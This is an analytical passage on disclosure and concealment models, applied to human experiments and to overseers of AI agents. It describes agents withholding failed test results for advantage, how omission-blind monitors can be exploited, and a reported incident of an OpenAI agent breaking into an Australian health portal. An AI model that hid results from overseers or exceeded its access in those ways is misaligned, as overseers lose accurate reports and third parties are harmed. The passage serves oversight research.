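Researchers seldom see when a manager learned something, so they estimate concealment from the pattern of forecasts over several years. In *The dynamics of concealment* (2022), Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues use a model in which managers build reputations. They estimate that managers know more than investors about half the time and that firms conceal information about 40% of the time. Concealment adds more to investors' uncertainty in this model than in the 2020 model by Bertomeu and colleagues.

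Reputation may explain part of the difference. If a forecast this year leads investors to expect one next year, a manager may withhold even fairly good news so that silence next year doesn't look suspicious. Neither model measures how long managers withhold a particular fact.

### What an overseer knows about an agent's timing

An overseer of a long-running agent may see only a few progress updates and a final report. If the final report mentions a failed test, the overseer cannot tell from it whether the test failed an hour ago or two weeks ago. Between the failure and the report, the overseer may have approved further work that it would have stopped had it known.

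A timestamped log shows when a result reached the agent, though not whether the agent noticed it. If the overseer can check the log whenever an update arrives, an agent that has a result can no longer pretend to be waiting for one. The overseer then has reason to be fully suspicious of the agent's silence from the moment the result appears in the log, so the agent gains nothing by delaying.

Timestamps help less if the overseer sees them only once the agent discloses the result, because the agent has already benefited from the higher estimates by then. The overseer could penalise late disclosure, but the agent may then choose never to disclose. Suppose the agent with x = 0.3 has only three reports to make. At the estimates in the first table, disclosing at once earns it 0.90 in total, disclosing in the third report earns 1.05, and never disclosing earns 1.01. A penalty of more than about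 0.04 for late disclosure would therefore lead this agent to hide x to the end. To get x disclosed at the start, the overseer would also have to penalise agents that never disclose, which requires finding out what they hid.

Fixed reporting points help most if the agent has to answer a question at each one, such as "Do you have a test result yet?" A truthful agent with a result must then disclose it or visibly refuse to answer, so it can conceal that it has one only until the next question. An agent willing to lie can answer no, but anyone who checks the log can see that the answer was false.

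The model by Acharya and colleagues implies that an agent that expects an audit on Friday has reason to withhold a middling result on Thursday. Unannounced audits would remove this incentive, though the agent could still withhold the result in the hope of getting a favourable one.

These results assume that the agent benefits from a high estimate before its final report. If only the final report counts, the agent gains nothing from a temporary delay. An agent may also delay for a good reason, such as trying to fix an error before reporting it. The models assume x is fixed, so they don't cover a problem that may be gone by the next report.

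None of the studies of AI agents described so far measured how long an agent waits to report a problem after encountering it. Most compared a single report with the record of the run. To test these models, researchers would need to collect several reports from each agent and record when each result appeared. They could then check whether agents report bad results later than good ones, and whether bad news from elsewhere prompts agents to disclose.

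### A company reporting to a government

One incident from 2026 has a detailed timeline, but the sender was a company. During an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. Dates are in Australian time.

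| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
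| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the portal goes offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

Other accounts date the breach to 18 June, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from that date. For almost eight weeks of that time, OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach, although its records contained the evidence. For the rest, it apparently knew but had not yet emailed the agency. It found the breach in a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so any mention of it in the agent's report had gone unnoticed.

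OpenAI knew for about four more weeks without telling the agency. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. We cannot tell from the timeline whether the investigation needed that long or the company had another reason to wait.

Growing suspicion cannot explain why OpenAI eventually wrote, because the Australian government had not detected the breach and so had no reason to infer anything from the company's silence. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and wanted investigators to examine why government systems had missed the breach.

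On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents. A government staffer's email, quoted by Information Age, cites news reports that the company would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Tom's Hardware reports that incidents affecting a third party go on OpenAI's "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible".

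A fixed deadline for disclosure makes silence easier to interpret, because someone who knows of an incident can ask questions once the deadline has passed. A rule to disclose "as soon as possible" sets no such date. If the deadline depends on when the company discovered the incident or finished investigating it, outsiders also need to know that date. In this case, they learned the date of discovery only after the company had disclosed the incident.

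## Receivers who do not treat silence as bad news

A reporting deadline makes silence easier to interpret, but this helps only if the receiver tries to interpret it. In most of the models so far, the receiver interprets silence correctly given its information, but a naive receiver draws no conclusion from it. If an agent's report contains no test result, a naive overseer rates the work as average. An agent with below-average work then gains by hiding the result, even if everyone knows it has one and could disclose it for free.

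### A mixture of naive and skeptical overseers

Suppose every agent in the running example knows x and can prove it at no cost. A share n of overseers are naive and rate a silent agent at 0.5. The rest reason correctly and rate it at t/2, the average quality of agents below the disclosure threshold t. The agent doesn't know which kind of overseer will read its report, so silence earns it an average estimate of

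0.5n + (1 − n)t/2.

An agent at the threshold does equally well by disclosing, which earns it t. Setting the two equal gives

t = n / (1 + n).

If half of the overseers are naive, a third of agents hide their results.

| Naive overseers (n) | Agents that hide x | True average of silent agents | Naive overseers' error per silent agent | Naive overseers' error averaged over all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
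| 1% | 1% | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

A few naive overseers cause less hiding than a little doubt about whether agents have evidence. With 1% naive overseers, about 1% of agents hide their results, whereas in Dye's model, a 1% chance that an agent is uninformed leads 9% of informed agents to hide theirs. This is because uninformed agents raise the average quality of silent agents, so even a careful overseer has to rate silent agents more highly, while naive overseers only misjudge them.

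In Dye's model, withholders gained at the expense of uninformed agents, and the average estimate stayed at 0.5. Here no agent loses, and when n is 0.5, the average estimate rises to about 0.56, entirely because the naive overseers make mistakes. An agent that does not yet know its x can therefore expect to gain from being able to withhold it.

Skeptical overseers give the naive ones little protection. Their skepticism makes silence less attractive, so fewer agents hide, but those that still do have worse work on average. When all overseers are naive, they overrate each silent agent by 0.25 on average. When half are skeptical, the naive ones overrate each silent agent by 0.33 on average, and their error averaged over all agents falls only from 0.125 to 0.11. Skeptical overseers also learn less, because without the naive ones they would learn every x, but now they know only the average x, 0.17,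 for the third of agents who stay silent.

When the decision is yes or no, skeptical overseers may not protect naive ones at all. Suppose each overseer approves work it rates at 0.4 or more, and agents care only about approval. An agent whose work is below 0.4 will be rejected if it discloses this, but it may be approved if it stays silent and a naive overseer reads its report. All such agents therefore stay silent, even if only one overseer in a hundred is naive. Skeptical overseers reject them all, but naive overseers approve them all, as they would if nobody were skeptical.

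The formula also applies if every overseer is partly naive and its estimate is a weighted average of 0.5 and the correct figure, with weight n on 0.5. An experiment that reports only average estimates therefore cannot distinguish a few very naive receivers from many slightly naive ones.

### How to recognise a naive receiver

The same amount of silence can have different causes. Each row of this table is a version of the running example in which a third of informed agents hide their results.

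| Cause of silence | True average of silent agents | Average estimate of silent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of agents are uninformed | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Disclosure costs 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Half of overseers are naive | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Only naive receivers rate silent senders above those senders' true average quality. To identify these receivers, a researcher has to know what the silent senders withheld, which is easy in a laboratory but hard elsewhere.

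A law that forces everyone to disclose can also help to show why agents had been silent. If the reason was a disclosure cost, the law would lower the ratings of the worst agents and raise those of agents between 0.17 and 0.33. If the reason was naive overseers, the average rating would fall for every agent that had been silent. A fall in the worst agents' ratings is therefore consistent with either explanation.

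### Silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple disclosure game in which senders could reveal or withhold what they knew. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they expected. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were correct. Senders thus appear to have responded sensibly to lenient receivers.

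Receivers also acted largely in line with their stated beliefs, so their mistakes came mainly from those beliefs. Many receivers thought too well of silent senders unless they got repeated feedback. *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018) summarises an earlier version of the study, in which players who received feedback on their interactions learned to play the equilibrium.

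Feedback makes receivers more skeptical because it shows them what silent senders were hiding. The overseer of an AI agent seldom gets such feedback automatically. If the agent leaves out a failed test, the overseer finds out only if it checks the log or the fault later causes trouble. An overseer that approves many reports without checking any could stay naive for a long time.

Earlier experiments had similar results. According to Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, two early studies of sellers found that unraveling worked well once players had some experience. But when King and Wallin gave sellers more ways to disclose and buyers did not know what those ways were, sellers disclosed less and buyers were not skeptical enough.

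Some silence in experiments comes from senders' mistakes. Benndorf and colleagues had subjects play workers who could pay to reveal their productivity. No subject played the receiver, and the payoffs were set so that disclosure by productive workers should have led others to disclose too. Workers still revealed too little, especially the less productive ones. A low disclosure rate is therefore weak evidence of naive receivers unless the researchers also measured what receivers believed.

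Receivers can also misread the evidence they do see. In the experiment with lettered balls, Farina and colleagues found that receivers were about as overoptimistic about selected balls as about concealed ones.

### When the worst case is harder to find

In most of these experiments, senders wanted to seem as good as possible, so receivers knew what kind of information they would want to hide. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet varied what senders wanted, in an experiment of 3,690 rounds with 354 subjects, mostly science students at two French engineering schools. In each round, the sender saw two cards, each yellow or blue, and could show both, one or neither. Two yellow cards, two blue cards and one of each were equally likely. The receiver then chose one of three actions, each correct for one combination, and earned 3 points for the correct choice and nothing otherwise.

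The sender's payoffs also depended on the receiver's action, but they differed between sessions. Both players could see all the payoffs, and after every round they learned the sender's cards and the receiver's choice. In some games the sender's wishes about which type to pass for formed a cycle, so some messages might have no worst-case type, meaning a type that none of the other possible senders wants to pass for.

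| Kind of game | Rounds | Is full disclosure an equilibrium? | How well full disclosure matched behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cycle, one type that wants to pass for another | 580 | yes | more than 80% to 90%, depending on the measure |
| No cycle, two such types | 1,280 | yes | well, but with significant departures |
| Cycle, but every message has a worst-case type | 650 | yes | only a small share |
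| Cycle, and at least one message has no worst-case type | 1,180 | no | not applicable |

Senders who wanted the receiver to know their cards nearly always showed both. Those who wanted to pass for another type tended to show one card or none, and they did better in games with cycles, while receivers did worse. Receivers rarely overlooked the evidence they had. For example, if they saw a yellow card, they seldom chose the action for two blue cards. But they had difficulty judging what a sender had not shown.

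The third row of the table shows that a receiver can fail to be skeptical without being naive. In these games, a sender with two yellow cards wants the receiver to guess two blue, a sender with two blue wants the receiver to guess two yellow, and a sender with one of each wants the receiver to guess correctly. The receiver can deter silence by always guessing one of each when the sender is silent, because a sender with two cards of the same color gains nothing from that guess. But a sender with one of each has no reason to stay silent, so the guess will almost always be wrong. A receiver who thinks about who would stay silent will therefore guess two yellow or two blue, which gives senders with those cards a reason to hide them.

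Hagenbach and Perez-Richet explain behaviour with a few steps of reasoning. Receivers first rule out combinations that contradict the cards they see. Senders with nothing to hide then disclose, and the others stay vague. Receivers next stop attributing vague messages to senders who would have disclosed, and senders adjust to that. More than 96% of receivers' choices and 85% of senders' choices were consistent with all the steps. These figures overstate how well players reasoned, because many of the choices gave them no opportunity to fail at a particular step. Where failure was possible, the failure rate reached 33% at the fourth step.

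*An experimental investigation of communication with evidence*, an early summary of this research, reports that receivers in the simpler games, those without cycles, tended to be skeptical of vague messages and became more skeptical with experience.

### Salad dressing and films

Researchers have also looked for naive receivers outside the laboratory, among shoppers. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after a US law made nutrition labels compulsory for most foods. Before the law, all low-fat dressings had a label, but most higher-fat ones did not. The unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat, which shows that unraveling had stopped partway. The producer of the lowest-fat unlabelled dressing could have set it apart by adding a label.

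Sales of the dressings with the most fat fell significantly once labels became compulsory. Producers can measure the fat in their own dressings, so doubt about what they knew can hardly explain their earlier silence. Mathios describes voluntary labelling as credible and cheap, which makes a large disclosure cost an unlikely explanation too. It is therefore plausible that producers stayed silent because shoppers were naive.

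But the fall in sales does not prove that shoppers were naive. Shoppers who judged unlabelled dressings correctly on average would still have underestimated the fat in the fattiest ones, and would have bought less of them after seeing the label. A fall in total sales of the previously unlabelled dressings would be stronger evidence. Some shoppers may also prefer a richer dressing, so a high-fat label may not be bad news for everyone. And a label on every bottle may make shoppers think about fat when they previously had not, which changes what they want as well as what they know.

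Films allow a more direct comparison, because reviews eventually reveal the quality of those that studios withheld from critics before release. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet report that Brown and colleagues (2012) found that consumers failed to infer the average quality of these films correctly. This kind of error distinguishes naivety among receivers from two other explanations for profitable withholding, a disclosure cost and doubt about whether the sender has evidence. A studio has a finished film to show, so an audience that knew it had withheld the film would have good reason to be suspicious.

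However, moviegoers may not have known that critics had not seen the film. Someone who looks at a poster may not notice that it has no quotations from critics, or may assume that reviews exist somewhere. The studio gains from these people, and also from those who know that critics have not seen the film but do not treat it as a bad sign. A notice stating this fact would help only the first group.

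### Overseers that do not notice what is missing

In a laboratory game, the receiver can see when the sender withholds evidence. An AI agent's report usually contains several paragraphs about other things, so omitting a test result leaves no gap in the text, and a hurried overseer may never ask whether there was a result.

An automated monitor can be naive by design. The detector built by Yang and colleagues checks only the claims a report makes. If such a monitor is the only receiver, an agent that leaves out a failure does as well as one that had no failure to report. The model behind the monitor might well flag the omission as suspicious if prompted to consider it, but the monitor's task does not include checking for omissions.

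None of the AI experiments described so far directly tests whether a language model treats silence as bad news. The model that judged file reviews for Smyth and colleagues could recognise an omitted gap, but it had a list of the unopened files, so it did not need to infer anything from silence. Huang and colleagues came closer by having a second model try to recover a tenant's private facts from an agent's reply, but their leakage score does not distinguish between what that model inferred from the words of the reply and what it inferred from an omission.

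In a direct test, researchers could give a model the rules of the running example, show it a silent sender and ask it to estimate x. They could then compare the estimate with the true average of x among silent senders. In a second version, they could bury the same omission in a long report to see whether the model misses the silence or notices it but draws no conclusion.

### Inferring what other traders know

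*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tests a related ability. Groups of three AI agents traded a security that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes and 0 if it was no. Each agent had private information, and together the three had enough to answer the question. To reach the right price, each agent had to infer what the others knew from their trades.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight language models at four levels of difficulty. The median price implied a probability of almost 1 for the correct answer at the two easier levels, 0.73 at the third, and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, at the fourth. The averages are much lower because some markets failed badly even when the problem was easy.

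The hardest level was a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle, which involves inference from silence. In the usual puzzle, people can see whether the others' faces are dirty but not their own. They infer whether their own is dirty partly from the fact that nobody else has announced an answer yet. Galanis's agents had to make similar inferences from trades, which required more than two levels of reasoning about what others knew. Human subjects tend to reach their limit at about the same point.

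In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did better than the earlier models at the three easier levels but about as badly at the hardest, where fewer markets were confidently wrong and more ended near 0.5. For an overseer, an uncertain estimate after silence is safer than a confident wrong one, but a sender can still gain by hiding information. In the running example, 0.5 is the estimate a naive overseer would give.

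Interpreting silence takes fewer steps in the running example. An overseer that stopped after two steps of the unraveling argument would rate silent agents at 0.125. Only agents below that would have reason to hide, and the overseer would overrate them by about 0.06 on average. A two-step limit would therefore do little harm in such a simple case, as long as the overseer takes the first step. The markets suggest that current models can take that step when the task calls for it, but they don't show whether models take it unprompted while reading a report.

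### Buying from an expert with something to gain

Erlei and Meub (*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, 2026) tested whether AI buyers consider what a better-informed seller stands to gain. Copies of GPT-5.1 played four experts and four consumers. Each consumer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while a full treatment cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the consumer.

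In one version, consumers could see which treatment they received, and experts had to charge the price they had set for it. A careful consumer can then judge an expert's incentives from the prices. An expert who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the full one earns 1 either way and so has no reason to give the wrong treatment, and the consumer gains 5 on average. If the expert cuts the full price to 6, the full treatment earns nothing. A selfish expert then gives everyone the cheap one, and the consumer's average gain falls to 2, even though the offer looks better.

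The AI consumers paid attention to how low prices were, not to the incentives behind them. They did not simply trust experts: when they played only once, most stayed out of the market unless experts were liable for solving the problem or had instructions to care about overall welfare. Over 16 rounds, a large majority learned to buy when prices were low enough, but experts without instructions to care about others continued to cheat them.

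GPT-5.1 had answered all the comprehension questions correctly, so the consumers apparently had the rules right but did not use them to predict what the experts would do. A receiver that doesn't consider what the other side would gain cannot start the chain of inferences behind unraveling. The experts, however, were choosing treatments and prices and had no evidence to show or withhold. The study covers one model, and its shopping decisions are only weak evidence of how a model reads an incomplete report.

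The two studies also give mixed clues about whether feedback would make AI receivers more skeptical, though neither tested feedback about withheld evidence. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told agents which factors had affected accuracy and profits in the earlier ones, but their markets became no more accurate. This was general advice, whereas the human players who learned to distrust silence had seen results after each round. Erlei and Meub's consumers saw their own payoffs after every round. If they made a loss, they could tell that their problem was unsolved and that the expert had given too little treatment. But a small gain could mean either that they had needed the expensive treatment or that an expert had charged them for it unnecessarily.

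An overseer can make omissions easier to notice by requiring agents to report on a form with an entry for each expected test. A missing result then leaves a blank, and even a simple program can detect it and send the report back. The form does not help with omitted problems that its designer did not anticipate, such as one the agent noticed while working on something else.
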